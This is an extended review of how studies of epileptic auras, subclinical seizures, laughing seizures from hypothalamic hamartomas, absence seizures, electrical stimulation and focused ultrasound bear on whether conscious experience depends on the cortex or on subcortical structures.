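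Electrodes can detect where a seizure starts only if they are near that place. *The temporopolar cortex plays a pivotal role in temporal lobe seizures* (2005) reports on 48 patients who had depth electrodes in the hippocampus and in the temporal pole, the front tip of the temporal lobe. In 23 of them, the pole began discharging before the hippocampus or at the same time. In the other 25, it began about 16 seconds after the hippocampus on average. The patients' symptoms did not distinguish the two groups, so a team with no electrode in the pole could easily have concluded that all 48 patients' seizures started in the hippocampus.

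The patient's signal is also late, because it takes a moment to notice a feeling and press a button. In some patients a discharge crosses between the inner and outer surfaces of the temporal lobe in under three seconds. By the time such a patient reports an aura that began in the hippocampus, the discharge may already have spread to the neocortex.

### Auras with an unchanged scalp EEG

Most auras, or focal aware seizures, show no seizure pattern on scalp EEG. *The Sensitivity of Scalp EEG at Detecting Seizures* (2022) covers 172 seizures recorded in 27 patients who had scalp and depth electrodes at the same time. The scalp EEG showed a seizure pattern in every seizure that spread to both sides of the brain and caused convulsions, in 97% of those that impaired awareness, and in only 33% of focal aware seizures.

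Earlier studies found similar or lower rates. *Significance of simple partial seizures in temporal lobe epilepsy* (Sirven, Sperling and colleagues, 1996) found EEG changes during auras in 28% of 183 patients who reported them, even with electrodes added under the base of the skull to get closer to the temporal lobe. *Electroencephalographic studies of simple partial seizures with subdural electrode recordings* (Devinsky, Sato and colleagues, 1989) covered seven patients. Electrodes on the surface of the brain detected 61 of 68 focal aware seizures, while scalp electrodes detected 6 of 55.

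In 32 of the 72 seizures that the 2022 study classed as missed, the scalp EEG did show an abnormality, but it was identical to one the patient also had between seizures, so it couldn't be recognised as a sign of a seizure. The missed seizures were also shorter, averaging 49 seconds compared with 109 for the detected ones, probably because a discharge needs time to recruit enough cortex. Electrodes on the surface of the brain can miss hippocampal activity too. *Comparison of depth and subdural electrodes in recording temporal lobe seizures* (Sperling and O'Connor, 1989) found that surface electrodes often missed auras that depth electrodes detected.

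These findings support part of the reply to van Lommel and Greyson, since they show that scalp electrodes can miss the activity that sets off an experience. But unlike a flat EEG, the unchanged EEG during an aura still shows the ordinary rhythms of a waking brain. Nearly all of the patient's neocortex is working normally, and no aura in these studies occurred while the cortex was silent.

An aura that scalp electrodes miss can also come from the neocortex rather than a deep structure, because a seizure in a small patch of neocortex can be too limited to detect at the scalp. *Surface-electromyography characteristics of clonic seizures with no scalp-EEG correlate* is about patients whose muscles jerk rhythmically during a seizure although the scalp EEG shows no change.

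### Discharges that nobody feels

Many discharges in the hippocampus of awake patients come with no experience, so such a discharge is not enough on its own to produce one. *Auras and subclinical seizures* (1990), a second study by Michael Sperling and Michael O'Connor, covers 40 patients with electrodes inside the skull. Twenty-three had subclinical seizures that stayed in a small area, and 11 had auras accompanied by a discharge. The two kinds of event usually looked identical on the recordings.

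Subclinical seizures are also frequent. *Characteristics and clinical significance of subclinical seizures* (Zangaladze, Nei and colleagues, 2008) reviewed intracranial recordings from 111 patients and found subclinical seizures in 71 (64%), who had 2,821 between them, or about 40 each. Most came from the medial temporal lobe, lasted about as long as auras and rarely spread beyond their starting point. Estimates from scalp recordings vary widely. *Characteristics of subclinical seizures in an adult epilepsy population* reports them in 26.7% of patients and cites other scalp studies with rates between 2.9% and 9.8%. Longer monitoring and more severe epilepsy both raise the figure. All these percentages are shares of patients, so they do not show what share of hippocampal seizures cause no symptoms. Nobody can calculate that without knowing how many seizures the electrodes missed.

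Seizures of this kind also occur in people with no diagnosis of epilepsy. In 2017 Lam's group reported recordings from foramen ovale electrodes in two women with Alzheimer's disease. One, aged 67, had been having spells of confusion that lasted days. In the first 12 hours the electrodes recorded three seizures in her medial temporal lobe, none of them visible on the scalp EEG. Neither she nor her husband had noticed anything. But she was asleep during all three, so they are weak evidence of whether she would have felt them awake. *Epileptic activity on foramen ovale electrodes is associated with sleep and tau* (Devulder, Vanderlinden and colleagues, 2024) describes a more useful case, a patient who had two seizures that the scalp EEG missed. One of them began while the patient was awake and produced no clinical sign.

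A patient who reports nothing may still have had an experience. Patients may overlook a faint feeling, particularly if nobody asks them at the right moment. A seizure in the hippocampus could also erase the memory of any experience it caused. Memory loss can't easily explain every case, though, because patients do remember auras whose discharges look the same. It seems more likely that activity in the hippocampus alone is often not enough to produce an experience. That would fit the single-neuron recordings in which medial temporal cells responded to pictures that patients did not consciously see.

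Schulze-Bonhage and San Antonio-Arce (2025), in *Semiology of seizures with temporo-polar or "medio-lateral" temporal origin*, estimate that a small local discharge causes symptoms in less than 10% of the cortex. In the temporal lobe, these areas are the ones for hearing and language and possibly the entorhinal cortex, which connects the hippocampus to the neocortex. They argue that a discharge elsewhere is silent until it spreads. Silent discharges are therefore to be expected in most of the neocortex, not only in deep structures such as the hippocampus.

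### Where the discharge is when an aura begins

The neurologist Pierre Gloor, working in Montreal, used depth electrodes to study patients who reported fear, déjà vu, memories and sometimes whole hallucinated scenes. He thought these experiences depended on the limbic structures, by which he meant the amygdala, the hippocampus and the parahippocampal gyrus (a strip of cortex beside the hippocampus). In *The role of the limbic system in experiential phenomena of temporal lobe epilepsy* (1982), he found that the experiences occurred only when limbic structures were active, and that the discharge did not have to involve the temporal neocortex. This is the strongest evidence from seizures that a vivid experience can begin without an abnormal discharge in the neocortex.

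But Gloor suggested that the limbic structures contributed to the experience by adding emotion to perceptions and memories that the neocortex was processing, and that this gave them their immediacy. His later review, *Experiential phenomena of temporal lobe epilepsy* (1990), includes the temporal neocortex among the areas where such experiences can arise.

The insula, a region of cortex folded beneath the temporal and frontal lobes, may account for some of the bodily auras. Isnard and colleagues placed electrodes there in 21 patients and described 81 seizures in *The role of the insular cortex in temporal lobe epilepsy* (2000). Every seizure involved the insula. In 19 patients the seizures spread there from elsewhere, usually by way of the hippocampus, and in the other two they began there. The symptoms during insular discharges were those that neurologists usually attribute to the medial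 temporal lobe. A rising feeling in the stomach might therefore begin only when the discharge reaches the insula. The study cannot show that it always does, because these were full seizures, many of which continued well past the aura.

The evidence about smell has a similar gap. *The Piriform Cortex and Human Focal Epilepsy* describes patients who smelled something while electrodes recorded discharges in the hippocampus or amygdala. None of them had an electrode in the piriform cortex, an old type of cortex next to the amygdala that receives signals directly from the organ of smell. The discharges could therefore have spread there without being recorded.

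The symptoms of seizures that start in the temporal pole may depend heavily on where the seizures spread. Schulze-Bonhage and San Antonio-Arce collected 78 cases and found that the most common symptom, a feeling in the stomach, occurred in only 22%. Fear occurred in 13% and déjà vu in 12%. Some patients also reported tunnel vision or a sense of leaving the body, which people more often associate with cardiac arrest. The reviewers attribute this variety to the different routes by which the discharges left the pole. But they had high or very high confidence in the starting point in only 28% of the patients, so some of the variety may come from seizures that began elsewhere.

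Some auras come with no change on the deep electrodes. *Prognostic significance of independent auras in temporal lobe seizures* (Sperling, Lieb and colleagues, 1989) describes recordings of 292 auras that did not develop into larger seizures. Most patients had changes at the medial temporal contacts during all or some of their auras. In the auras without changes, the discharges were either too small for the contacts to pick up or in a place the electrodes did not cover.

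Auras may begin only once a discharge reaches the amygdala, the insula or the neocortex, but nobody has shown this. Ruling out spread would require electrode contacts in every area the hippocampus connects to, and no patient has a medical need for that many. The hippocampus is itself cortex, so even an aura caused by a discharge confined to it would not support the view that subcortical structures are enough for conscious experience.

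### Laughter from the hypothalamus

Hypothalamic hamartomas are a better test of the subcortical view. They are benign growths of misplaced but otherwise ordinary tissue, attached to the hypothalamus and present from birth, and their neurons can start seizures. The typical seizure is a sudden burst of laughter that lasts less than a minute and is unrelated to what is happening around the patient. Some patients cry instead. The scalp EEG often shows no change.

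Neurologists long suspected that laughing seizures in people with a hypothalamic hamartoma, a growth in the hypothalamus, began in the cortex and that the growth was only a marker of wider damage. Kuzniecky and colleagues tested this in *Intrinsic epileptogenesis of hypothalamic hamartomas in gelastic epilepsy* (1997). A depth electrode in the hamartoma recorded the seizures starting there, and destroying tissue in it stopped them. The team also injected a tracer during laughing seizures and found that blood flow increased in the hamartoma, the hypothalamus and the thalamus, but not in the cortex.

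This is good evidence that a subcortical structure can start a seizure and produce the movements of laughter. It is much weaker evidence about feeling, because people can laugh without being amused. Many patients say that they feel nothing funny when they laugh, and some find the seizures unpleasant, though others do feel cheerful. In *"Pressure to laugh"* (2000), Sturm, Andermann and Berkovic described three patients with small hamartomas who felt an urge to laugh, often without laughing aloud. An observer who relied on behaviour would have wrongly attributed amusement to the patients who laughed without feeling it, and would have missed the urge in those who did not laugh aloud.

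That urge is the most interesting of these findings for a subcorticalist, because it is a simple feeling with a motive attached, which Merker and Solms expect the upper brainstem and hypothalamus to produce, and the discharge that causes it starts in subcortical tissue. But these patients have a complete cortex, and the hypothalamus has a direct route to it. Fibres run from the mammillary bodies, at the back of the hypothalamus, to the front of the thalamus and on to the cingulate cortex, on the inner side of each hemisphere. A signal could have taken this route without showing up on the blood-flow maps, because the method averages over many seconds and can miss weak or brief activity.

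Recordings have shown that seizures can spread from a hypothalamic hamartoma to the cortex. Kahane and colleagues, in *From hypothalamic hamartoma to cortex* (2003), placed electrodes in both the growth and the cortex. Laughing seizures involved the hamartoma, while other kinds in the same patients involved the frontal or temporal cortex. Many patients develop these other kinds as they get older.

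The cortex can also produce laughter, with or without amusement, in people who have no hamartoma. *Mirth, laughter and gelastic seizures* (Arroyo and colleagues, 1993) describes a patient whose seizures began around the cingulate cortex and caused laughter without amusement. In two other patients, stimulating the underside of the temporal lobe caused laughter with amusement. The paper suggests that the cingulate region handles the act of laughing and the temporal region its emotional content. Three patients are too few to establish this, but it gives corticalists a plausible account of why some hamartoma patients feel amused. The discharge would start the laughter from below the cortex, and the amusement would appear when the temporal cortex became involved. Nobody has yet compared recordings from that area in patients who do and do not feel amused.

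### Why some temporal lobe seizures abolish awareness

A seizure in one temporal lobe often leaves the patient staring and unresponsive. This is puzzling because surgeons can remove the same lobe without loss of consciousness. Two explanations are that the discharge spreads to the opposite temporal lobe or that it disrupts language and memory, so that the patient only appears unaware. The Yale neurologist Hal Blumenfeld has proposed another, the network inhibition hypothesis. In his account, the discharge spreads to deep structures that suppress the brain's arousal systems. Without support from those systems, the neocortex falls into slow waves like those of deep sleep, even in areas the seizure never reaches.

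Blumenfeld's group first found signs of this in maps of blood flow during seizures. *Positive and negative network correlations in temporal lobe epilepsy* (2004) reports that when patients lost awareness, blood flow increased in the temporal lobe and in midline structures below the cortex, and fell across the frontal and parietal association cortex on both sides. Larger increases in the midline thalamus were associated with larger decreases in the association cortex. Seizures that spared awareness showed no such widespread changes.

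In *Impaired consciousness in temporal lobe seizures* (2010), Englot, Blumenfeld and colleagues analyzed intracranial recordings of 63 seizures in 26 patients. Reviewers who did not know what the recordings showed judged from video whether each patient had remained responsive. In seizures that impaired responsiveness, the frontal and parietal cortex on both sides produced more slow waves, at one to two per second. The discharge also spread to the opposite temporal lobe more often in those seizures, so the human data alone do not distinguish Blumenfeld's explanation from the older one. The slow waves help explain why scalp EEG detects nearly all seizures that impair awareness but few auras, since slow activity across both hemispheres is easy to detect.

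The evidence for a subcortical cause comes from rats. In *Cortical deactivation induced by subcortical network dysfunction in limbic seizures* (2009), Englot and colleagues set off seizures by stimulating the hippocampus. The rats stopped moving. Their hippocampus, septum (a small structure near the midline) and medial thalamus fired rapidly, but in the frontal cortex slow waves appeared, neurons fired less and blood flow fell.

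The team then cut the fornix, the main bundle of fibres from the hippocampus to structures below the cortex. The hippocampus still had seizures, but the slow waves disappeared and the animals no longer froze. Stimulating the septum, which is further along the proposed route, caused both slow waves and freezing without a seizure. These interventions are much stronger evidence for the route than a correlation would be.

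In *Decreased subcortical cholinergic arousal in focal seizures* (2015), Motelow and colleagues found that acetylcholine-releasing cells in the brainstem and basal forebrain fired less during hippocampal seizures in rats. Levels of acetylcholine, which helps keep the cortex awake, also fell in the cortex and thalamus.

In patients, by contrast, Arthuis and colleagues report in *Impaired consciousness during temporal lobe seizures is related to increased long-distance cortical-subcortical synchronization* (2009) that the thalamus and the parietal cortex became more synchronised as awareness declined. They argue that excessive synchrony blocks the flexible exchange of information that consciousness requires under global workspace theory. This process and the one Blumenfeld proposes may both occur, perhaps at different stages of a seizure. Only Blumenfeld's has support from experiments that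 interrupt it, though these used rats, and a rat that stops moving is only a rough model of a patient who loses awareness.

Corticalists can readily accept Blumenfeld's account, in which the arousal systems are an enabling condition and awareness disappears because the cortex stops working properly. Merker's view can also explain the loss of awareness. A seizure that suppresses the arousal systems may also disrupt a central system in the upper brainstem, and that disruption would then be why patients lose awareness, with the slow waves as a side effect. A researcher would have to put the cortex into slow waves without affecting the brainstem, or disrupt the brainstem system without causing slow waves in the cortex, to decide between the two explanations.

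It is also unclear what these patients have lost, because the studies measured responsiveness, and a person who cannot answer or remember might still have experienced something. Berlucchi and Marzi (2019), in *Neuropsychology of Consciousness*, note that researchers have interpreted such seizures as brief vegetative states, but that a minimal form of consciousness may remain in some cases.

### Absence seizures and the centrencephalic system

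An absence seizure consists almost entirely of a lapse of consciousness. A child stops in mid-sentence with a blank stare, then carries on a few seconds later as if nothing had happened. Many children don't know there was a gap. Penfield and Jasper called these seizures a unique opportunity to study the basis of consciousness in the brain, and Merker retraces how the seizures led them to propose a central system below the cortex.

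Penfield and Jasper began with the EEG. During an absence seizure, a pattern of spikes and slow waves repeats about three times a second, and even the first abnormal spike appears in both hemispheres at once. A discharge that began in one patch of cortex should take time to cross to the other side, so they inferred that it began in a central place equally connected to both hemispheres.

Their operations seemed to confirm this. When they stimulated the exposed cortex to map its functions, they sometimes set off a seizure by accident. Over hundreds of operations they produced every other kind of seizure but never saw the full pattern of an absence seizure. But in 1947 Jasper and a colleague had evoked a similar pattern in cats by stimulating the thalamus near the midline.

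Penfield and Jasper's argument also relied on awake patients, who lost particular abilities or kinds of information after large removals of cortex but remained conscious. A seizure of apparently central origin, by contrast, removed consciousness and little else. They concluded that the brain completes its highest level of integration in the centrencephalic system, which lay below the cortex but ranked above it in control. They placed this system in the core of the midbrain and in parts of the thalamus that include the intralaminar nuclei, which Fang and colleagues later described as a gate to perception.

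Most of their contemporaries disagreed. Berlucchi and Marzi recall one comparison of the brainstem's arousal system to the janitors who heat a university's classrooms. They think this comparison understated the system's role. Researchers have since found many arousal systems that use different chemical transmitters and respond to different emotional and motivational conditions. Together, these systems could influence what an experience is like as well as whether it occurs.

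The more damaging objection was that absence seizures appear to start in the cortex. In 1974 the French neurologist Jean Bancaud and his colleagues stimulated the inner surface of the frontal lobe in patients and produced absence seizures with the typical EEG pattern, which Penfield and Jasper had never managed. In *Generalized epilepsies*, Luders, Lesser and colleagues reviewed the evidence and concluded that seizures involving both hemispheres from the start are mainly cortical in origin and lie on a continuum with seizures that begin in one place.

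Experiments on rats with inherited absence epilepsy have since traced the start of the seizures to the cortex. *Cortical focus drives widespread corticothalamic networks during spontaneous absence seizures in rats* (2002), by Meeren and colleagues, reports simultaneous recordings from the cortex and thalamus. For the first half-second of a seizure, a small area of the somatosensory cortex that represents the face led all the other recording sites. After that, the cortex and thalamus drove each other. In 2009 Polack, Charpier and colleagues blocked nerve firing in the face area with a toxin, and the seizures stopped in both the cortex and the connected part of the thalamus. A seizure can therefore start locally and still look simultaneous on both sides, because the discharge spreads through the cortex faster than Penfield and Jasper's equipment could show.

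These rats are an imperfect model, because their discharges repeat at about eight per second and there is no sign that children's seizures start in the face area. But brain imaging in children also points to the cortex. Bai, Blumenfeld and colleagues, in *Dynamic time course of typical childhood absence seizures* (2010), found that fMRI signals in parts of the frontal and parietal cortex began to rise more than five seconds before the EEG pattern appeared, whereas signals in the thalamus changed later.

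Merker accepts that modern methods have qualified the original account, but writes that the involvement of the upper brainstem in absence epilepsy "has stood the test of time". Whether it has depends on what "upper brainstem" covers. Penfield and Jasper included much of the thalamus, which is certainly involved, since the rhythm cannot continue without it. The evidence for involvement of the midbrain, on which subcorticalists now mainly rely, is much weaker.

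Merker also notes that patients may continue complicated actions during a seizure, and even speak automatically, which implies that much of their cortex is still organised. He adds that some children with hydranencephaly have absence seizures. Automatic speech shows that an active cortex is not enough for awareness, but corticalists already accept that. They can reply that the areas responsible for awareness have failed while those for habitual speech still work.

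A cortical onset therefore removes Penfield and Jasper's main reason for locating the system centrally. It does not refute the system, because a seizure can abolish consciousness by disrupting a region far from where it started. In Blumenfeld's rats, seizures that began in the hippocampus abolished responsiveness by disrupting the brainstem and basal forebrain.

### Triggering an experience and generating it

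The same reasoning applies to auras. A discharge in the amygdala that precedes fear might itself be what the patient feels, or it might drive other areas that generate the fear, or release those areas from control. In each case, the discharge would come before the patient's report. This sequence shows that the discharge can trigger fear in a person whose brain is otherwise awake and intact.

Surgery can partly test whether a structure generates an aura or only triggers it, because removing the structure should end the aura for good unless other tissue can produce it. According to *Auras and experiential responses arising in the temporal lobe*, auras often persist after surgery on the medial temporal lobe, even in patients whose larger seizures have stopped. The paper suggests that the experiences depend on a wide network and may eventually become established in the neocortex, as memories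 do. *Ecstatic Epileptic Seizures*, a review of seizures that bring intense bliss, mentions a patient whose ecstatic symptoms appeared even after surgeons had removed the scarred part of the medial temporal lobe.

These cases are evidence that the removed tissue was not the only source of the experience, though surgeons often leave part of the hippocampus or amygdala behind, and this remnant could be responsible. An aura that disappears after surgery is less informative, because the surgeons may have removed the tissue that generated the experience, or they may have removed only the place where the discharge began and left the rest of the network intact with nothing to trigger it.

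## Electrical and ultrasound stimulation of deep structures

Electrical stimulation lets experimenters choose where and when activity begins, which they cannot do with a seizure. They pass a brief current between two neighbouring contacts on an electrode and ask what the patient notices. The patient does not know when the current is on, and the experimenters can repeat a trial or move to another pair of contacts. If a feeling reliably comes on with the current, activity at that site helped to cause it. As with auras, though, the site may have caused the feeling by driving other areas that generate it.

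### Memories, déjà vu and fear

Most reports come from epilepsy patients, whose doctors stimulate the brain through depth electrodes to find the source of the seizures. Penfield found that stimulating the outer surface of the temporal lobe sometimes produced a "dreamy state", in which patients had vivid, memory-like hallucinations or felt that they had lived through the present moment before. Halgren, Walter and colleagues produced the same state by stimulating the hippocampus and amygdala (*Mental phenomena evoked by electrical stimulation of the human hippocampal formation*, 1978). According to *Anatomical origin of déjà vu and vivid 'memories'* (1994), Gloor later suggested that stimulating the outer surface produces the state only when the resulting discharge spreads inwards.

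Mariani, Balestrini and colleagues (2021), in *Intracerebral electrical stimulations of the temporal lobe*, analysed 1,529 stimulations in 108 patients, at currents of 0.2 to 5 milliamps. Trains of 50 pulses per second produced some response 48% of the time, compared with 14% for single pulses once a second. The most common response from the hippocampus and the amygdala was a bodily sensation, such as nausea or a feeling in the stomach. Fear, déjà vu and similar experiences followed fewer than one stimulation in ten.

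| Site | Stimulations | Any response | Fear, déjà vu and similar | Of these, with an after-discharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 578 | 171 (30%) | 37 (6%) | 33 of 37 |
| Parahippocampal gyrus | 232 | 56 (24%) | 13 (6%) | 10 of 13 |
| Amygdala | 144 | 43 (30%) | 11 (8%) | 8 of 11 |

Electrical stimulation rarely produces illusions or complex hallucinations, even in patients who are prone to them. *Spatial distribution and hemispheric asymmetry of electrically evoked experiential phenomena* covers 19 patients who each had at least one during stimulation, but only 130 of their 5,857 stimulations (2%) produced one.

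*Memory scrutinized through electrical brain stimulation* (Curot, Busigny and colleagues, 2017) reviews 80 years of evoked memories. About 94% of the stimulations that brought back a memory were in the temporal lobe, although doctors had also stimulated frontal and parietal areas involved in remembering. Most of the memories contained little detail. Only stimulation of the hippocampus evoked memories of particular events, while stimulation of the neighbouring rhinal cortex mostly evoked general knowledge about the patient's own life. *Brain stimulation and elicited memories* (2022) discusses the possibility that many of these are new mental constructions that patients mistake for memories, though they would still be experiences evoked by stimulation.

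### How far the activity spreads

The last column of the table gives the number of after-discharges, which are periods of rhythmic activity that start during or immediately after the stimulation and last at least a second. An after-discharge resembles a small seizure and may spread well beyond the electrode. After-discharges accompanied 33 of the 37 experiences from the hippocampus, so few of those experiences can be traced to the stimulated tissue alone.

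Amygdala stimulation provides more cases without an after-discharge. In *Integrative roles of human amygdala subdivisions*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) classified 250 responses to currents of 0.5 to 8 milliamps in 48 patients. Forty-six responses (18%) were emotional, and 74 (30%) came with an after-discharge. In eight patients, the team evoked emotions 25 times with no after-discharge and no resemblance to the patient's usual seizures. Twenty-two of these were unpleasant, including fear, disgust and grief. The average current was 1.9 milliamps, and responses with after-discharges took stronger currents. The percentages are shares of the responses, so they do not show how often stimulating the amygdala produces an emotion.

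In a later review, *Mental phenomena induced by stimulation in the limbic system*, Halgren concluded that evoked experiences are generally not due to epilepsy or to gross spread of activity. *Acute Effects and the Dreamy State Evoked by Deep Brain Electrical Stimulation* gives some support to his claim about epilepsy. It describes two people without epilepsy who had electrodes in the amygdala to treat post-traumatic stress disorder. Both had vivid imagery with sounds, smells and emotions while remaining fully aware of their surroundings. The hippocampal figures make his claim about spread harder to accept. The absence of an after-discharge also shows only that no rhythmic activity continued after the current stopped, and ordinary signals could still have travelled to other areas while it was on.

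### Bodily changes without feelings

Stimulating the amygdala can change the state of the body without the patient feeling anything. In *Human amygdala stimulation effects on emotion physiology and emotional experience* (2020), Inman, Bijanki and colleagues measured heart rate and skin conductance, which rises with sweating. According to Emory Health Sciences, the team stimulated one side of the brain in nine patients, and only one noticed, feeling strong sensations related to fear. In the others, the heart slowed and skin conductance rose. When the team stimulated both sides at once, a second patient smelled "burnt peppermint" and, at higher voltages, spoke of feeling "weird" and of "joy".

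This result fits LeDoux's view that an unconscious threat detector can prepare the body for danger. It also weakens the case for inferring that an animal feels fear because its heart races or its skin sweats. Patients might have failed to mention a faint emotion, but they would probably have noticed a strong one.

Inman's study does little to challenge Solms and Merker, who place basic feelings in the upper brainstem. All the electrodes were in the basolateral amygdala, so a subcorticalist could say that the current set off bodily reactions without reaching the system that produces feelings.

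### Strong emotions from the midbrain and nearby sites

Stimulation in or near the brainstem can produce much stronger emotions. In 1999 Bejjani and colleagues described a 65-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease and no history of depression. While testing electrodes implanted to treat her movement problems, her doctors stimulated the left substantia nigra, a midbrain structure involved in movement. Within seconds she became profoundly sad, wept, and said that she no longer wanted to live. The depression disappeared less than 90 seconds after they switched off the current.

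Coppola (2023), in *A review of the sufficient conditions for consciousness*, cites this case alongside reports that stimulating the nucleus accumbens, a subcortical structure involved in reward, produced intense pleasure, and that stimulating the hypothalamus produced complex negative emotions. Stimulating the cortex usually has less effect. In one review of 1,537 cortical stimulations in 67 patients, stimulating sites in the prefrontal and posterior medial cortex rarely changed what patients experienced. Coppola takes this contrast to suggest that the older, subcortical structures have a primary role in consciousness.

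The contrast shows that small disturbances in these structures have large effects, but it does not show that feelings arise there. Midbrain cells send fibres to much of the brain, so a small current there can alter activity in many places. Coppola accepts that the effects of stimulation may come from other parts of a larger network.

Solms and the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp also argue, in *The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits* (2012), that researchers can detect feelings in animals by testing whether deep stimulation acts as a reward or a punishment. If a rat keeps pressing a lever that sends current into its brain, the stimulation probably feels good. This behaviour is better evidence of feeling than a reflex is, because the rat learns a new action to get the stimulation. But a corticalist can reply that reward might shape learning without any feeling, and that any pleasure could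 arise in the rat's intact cortex.

### Whether the current acts through the cortex

Corticalists gave Scientific American a similar answer about patients, saying that emotions evoked by deep stimulation could come from activity further downstream, higher in the brain. This is anatomically plausible because a current excites nerve fibres near the electrode, including some that are only passing through, and those fibres carry signals elsewhere.

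Zhang and colleagues measured this spread in ten patients by sending single pulses into the amygdala and recording the responses in other areas. Signals appeared within 10 to 50 milliseconds in the orbitofrontal cortex (above the eyes), the cingulate cortex, the insula and several other regions. A patient takes far longer than that to notice and describe a feeling, so the cortex has time to take part. In Bejjani's patient, scans during the depression showed increased blood flow in the left orbitofrontal cortex. Her cortex evidently responded to the midbrain stimulation, but it may not have generated the sadness. The midbrain could have generated it and passed signals up to the cortex, which she needed in either case to describe how she felt.

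A better test would keep the current near the level at which a patient notices a feeling on about half the trials, while recording widely from the cortex. Corticalists should expect cortical activity to differ between felt and unfelt trials before the patient reports anything. If patients repeatedly described a feeling when nothing in the cortex had changed beforehand, that would be strong evidence against the downstream explanation. Electrodes alone cover too little of the cortex to show that nothing in it changed. *Causal Mapping of Emotion Networks in the Human Brain* describes a method that combines electrical stimulation with fMRI, which would cover the areas the electrodes miss, but with less precise timing.

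There is also a technical obstacle, which van der Plas, Roux and colleagues describe in *Characterizing neuronal and population responses to electrical stimulation*. The stimulating current overwhelms the signal in ordinary depth electrodes, so they can record only from sites some distance away. The team worked around this in the hippocampus by using electrodes with fine wires.

Even a good recording might not settle the question, because subcorticalists also expect the cortex to be active when a patient reports a feeling. Temporarily silencing the parts of the cortex that respond to the current would be more decisive. If the patient still reported the feeling, those parts would not be generating it. If the reports stopped, those parts might have been generating the feeling, or the patient might have lost only the ability to notice and describe it.

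### Waking anaesthetised monkeys

Experiments on monkeys have combined stimulation of the thalamus with detailed recordings from the cortex. In 2020 Redinbaugh and colleagues studied macaques that were awake, asleep or anaesthetised with isoflurane or propofol. They recorded from the central lateral nucleus, one of the intralaminar nuclei of the thalamus, and from the layers of the frontal and parietal cortex. Activity in the thalamus and the deep layers of the cortex varied most with the monkeys' level of consciousness.

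The team then stimulated the central lateral nucleus without stopping the anaesthetic. The monkeys opened their eyes and moved their faces and limbs. The effect depended on the site and frequency of stimulation, and 50 pulses per second worked best. In the cortex, slow waves weakened, neurons in the deep layers fired more, and signals between layers and areas became more like those of an awake monkey.

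Tasserie and colleagues did a similar experiment in 2022 with propofol and fMRI. Stimulating the central thalamus roused the monkeys, but only while the current was on. It also increased activity in the prefrontal, parietal and cingulate cortex. Stimulating the ventrolateral thalamus did not have these effects, so they depended on which part of the thalamus was stimulated. The team also played sequences of tones that sometimes broke an established pattern. Anaesthesia had disrupted the brain's widespread response to these breaks, and central thalamic stimulation restored it. The team concluded that awareness had returned along with arousal.

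That conclusion assumes, as supporters of workspace theory do, that a widespread response to a broken pattern is a sign of conscious access. A monkey cannot report whether it heard anything. Coppola, who reviews three such studies, notes that they do not establish how much of the monkeys' behaviour reflects awareness rather than physiological arousal.

The experiments favour neither the cortical nor the brainstem view. Corticalists would expect a monkey to wake when stimulating the thalamus restores the cortex to its normal working state. Penfield and Jasper would have expected the same, since their central system included the intralaminar nuclei. In both experiments the cortex recovered along with the behaviour, so neither shows what the monkeys could have done if the cortex had not recovered. A monkey that woke and responded to its surroundings while its cortex remained in slow waves would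 be a much greater problem for corticalists, though they could still say that it was acting without experience.

### How focused ultrasound works

Until recently, stimulating these structures in a person required surgery, so researchers could study only patients. Magnetic stimulation from outside the head works only near the brain's surface, but transcranial focused ultrasound reaches deeper. A device on the head sends pressure waves through the skull and focuses them on a target, so the pressure is high enough to affect neurons only around that point.

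According to Freeman and colleagues, the smallest spot ultrasound can be focused on is about one wavelength across, which is the speed of sound divided by the frequency. Sound travels through tissue at about 1,500 metres per second, so at 500,000 cycles per second the focus is about 3 millimetres wide. A higher frequency would make it smaller, but the skull would absorb more of the wave, so researchers generally stay below a million cycles per second. In practice, the focus can stretch for tens of millimetres along the beam. The skull also bends the waves, and researchers often use a CT scan to correct for this.

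How the waves affect neurons is less clear. They probably open channels in the cell membrane that respond to mechanical force, but other mechanisms may contribute. Researchers cannot yet reliably predict whether a given setting will excite or suppress the target. The effects can outlast the stimulation. In one study of monkeys, 40 seconds of ultrasound changed brain connectivity for more than an hour. The device can also make audible sounds that might themselves affect the brain, so experimenters often mask the sound or compare the results with those of unfocused ultrasound.

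### A joint programme by opponents

Freeman and Michel propose using this method to find out which brain activity produces conscious perception. Freeman suspects that the cortex sends its information down to a bottleneck in older structures, where it becomes a single stream of experience. In MIT News' *This new tool could tell us how consciousness works* (2026), he hypothesizes that pain may be subcortical. Michel still thinks consciousness depends on the cortex. Their collaboration is part of a wider effort at MIT, which Freeman told NeurologyLive (2025) involves about ten faculty members, including biologists, physicists and philosophers.

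The first experiments will not test the disagreement between them. They plan to begin with the visual cortex and then move to the frontal cortex. One proposal is to suppress the prefrontal cortex on both sides in healthy volunteers and look for signs of blindsight. In one task, the volunteers would say whether a faint target had appeared. In another, they would say which of two intervals contained it. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of such judgements, measures sensitivity with an index called d′ and predicts that

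d′ (two intervals) = √2 × d′ (yes or no).

The gap is larger in blindsight, where patients can often pick the right interval but do much worse when asked whether anything was there. They may also be unable to tell their good guesses from bad ones. One patient, G.Y., was right 75% of the time on a visual task but could not bet sensibly on his answers.

If suppressing the prefrontal cortex produced the same pattern, researchers could compare seen and unseen stimuli in healthy people while keeping performance equal. They would also have evidence that the prefrontal cortex contributes to seeing, or at least to judging what was seen. Either result would fit corticalism, whose supporters already disagree about the role of the prefrontal cortex.

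### What ultrasound has shown so far

*Targeting central thalamus with transcranial ultrasound reduces arousal in healthy volunteers* (Hopkins, Cain and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant recent experiment. The team tested 27 people before and after ultrasound at settings that other studies suggest suppress brain activity. In separate sessions, they targeted the central thalamus, the pulvinar (a nearby part of the thalamus involved in visual attention) or nothing, as a sham. The volunteers pressed a button whenever a counter appeared on a screen, a task on which tired people slow down and lose concentration. After ultrasound to the central thalamus, responses were about 9 milliseconds slower than in the sham session, and the odds of a lapse in attention were 64% higher. Ultrasound to the pulvinar didn't have these effects, but in another task it reduced responses to things on the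 opposite side of the visual field.

These effects are small, and everyone stayed awake. But the different results from two neighbouring targets are good evidence that ultrasound can reach a particular region deep in a healthy person's brain. They are also consistent with what the monkey experiments found about the role of the central thalamus. Corticalists and subcorticalists both accept that the central thalamus helps to regulate arousal, so the finding does not favour either view.

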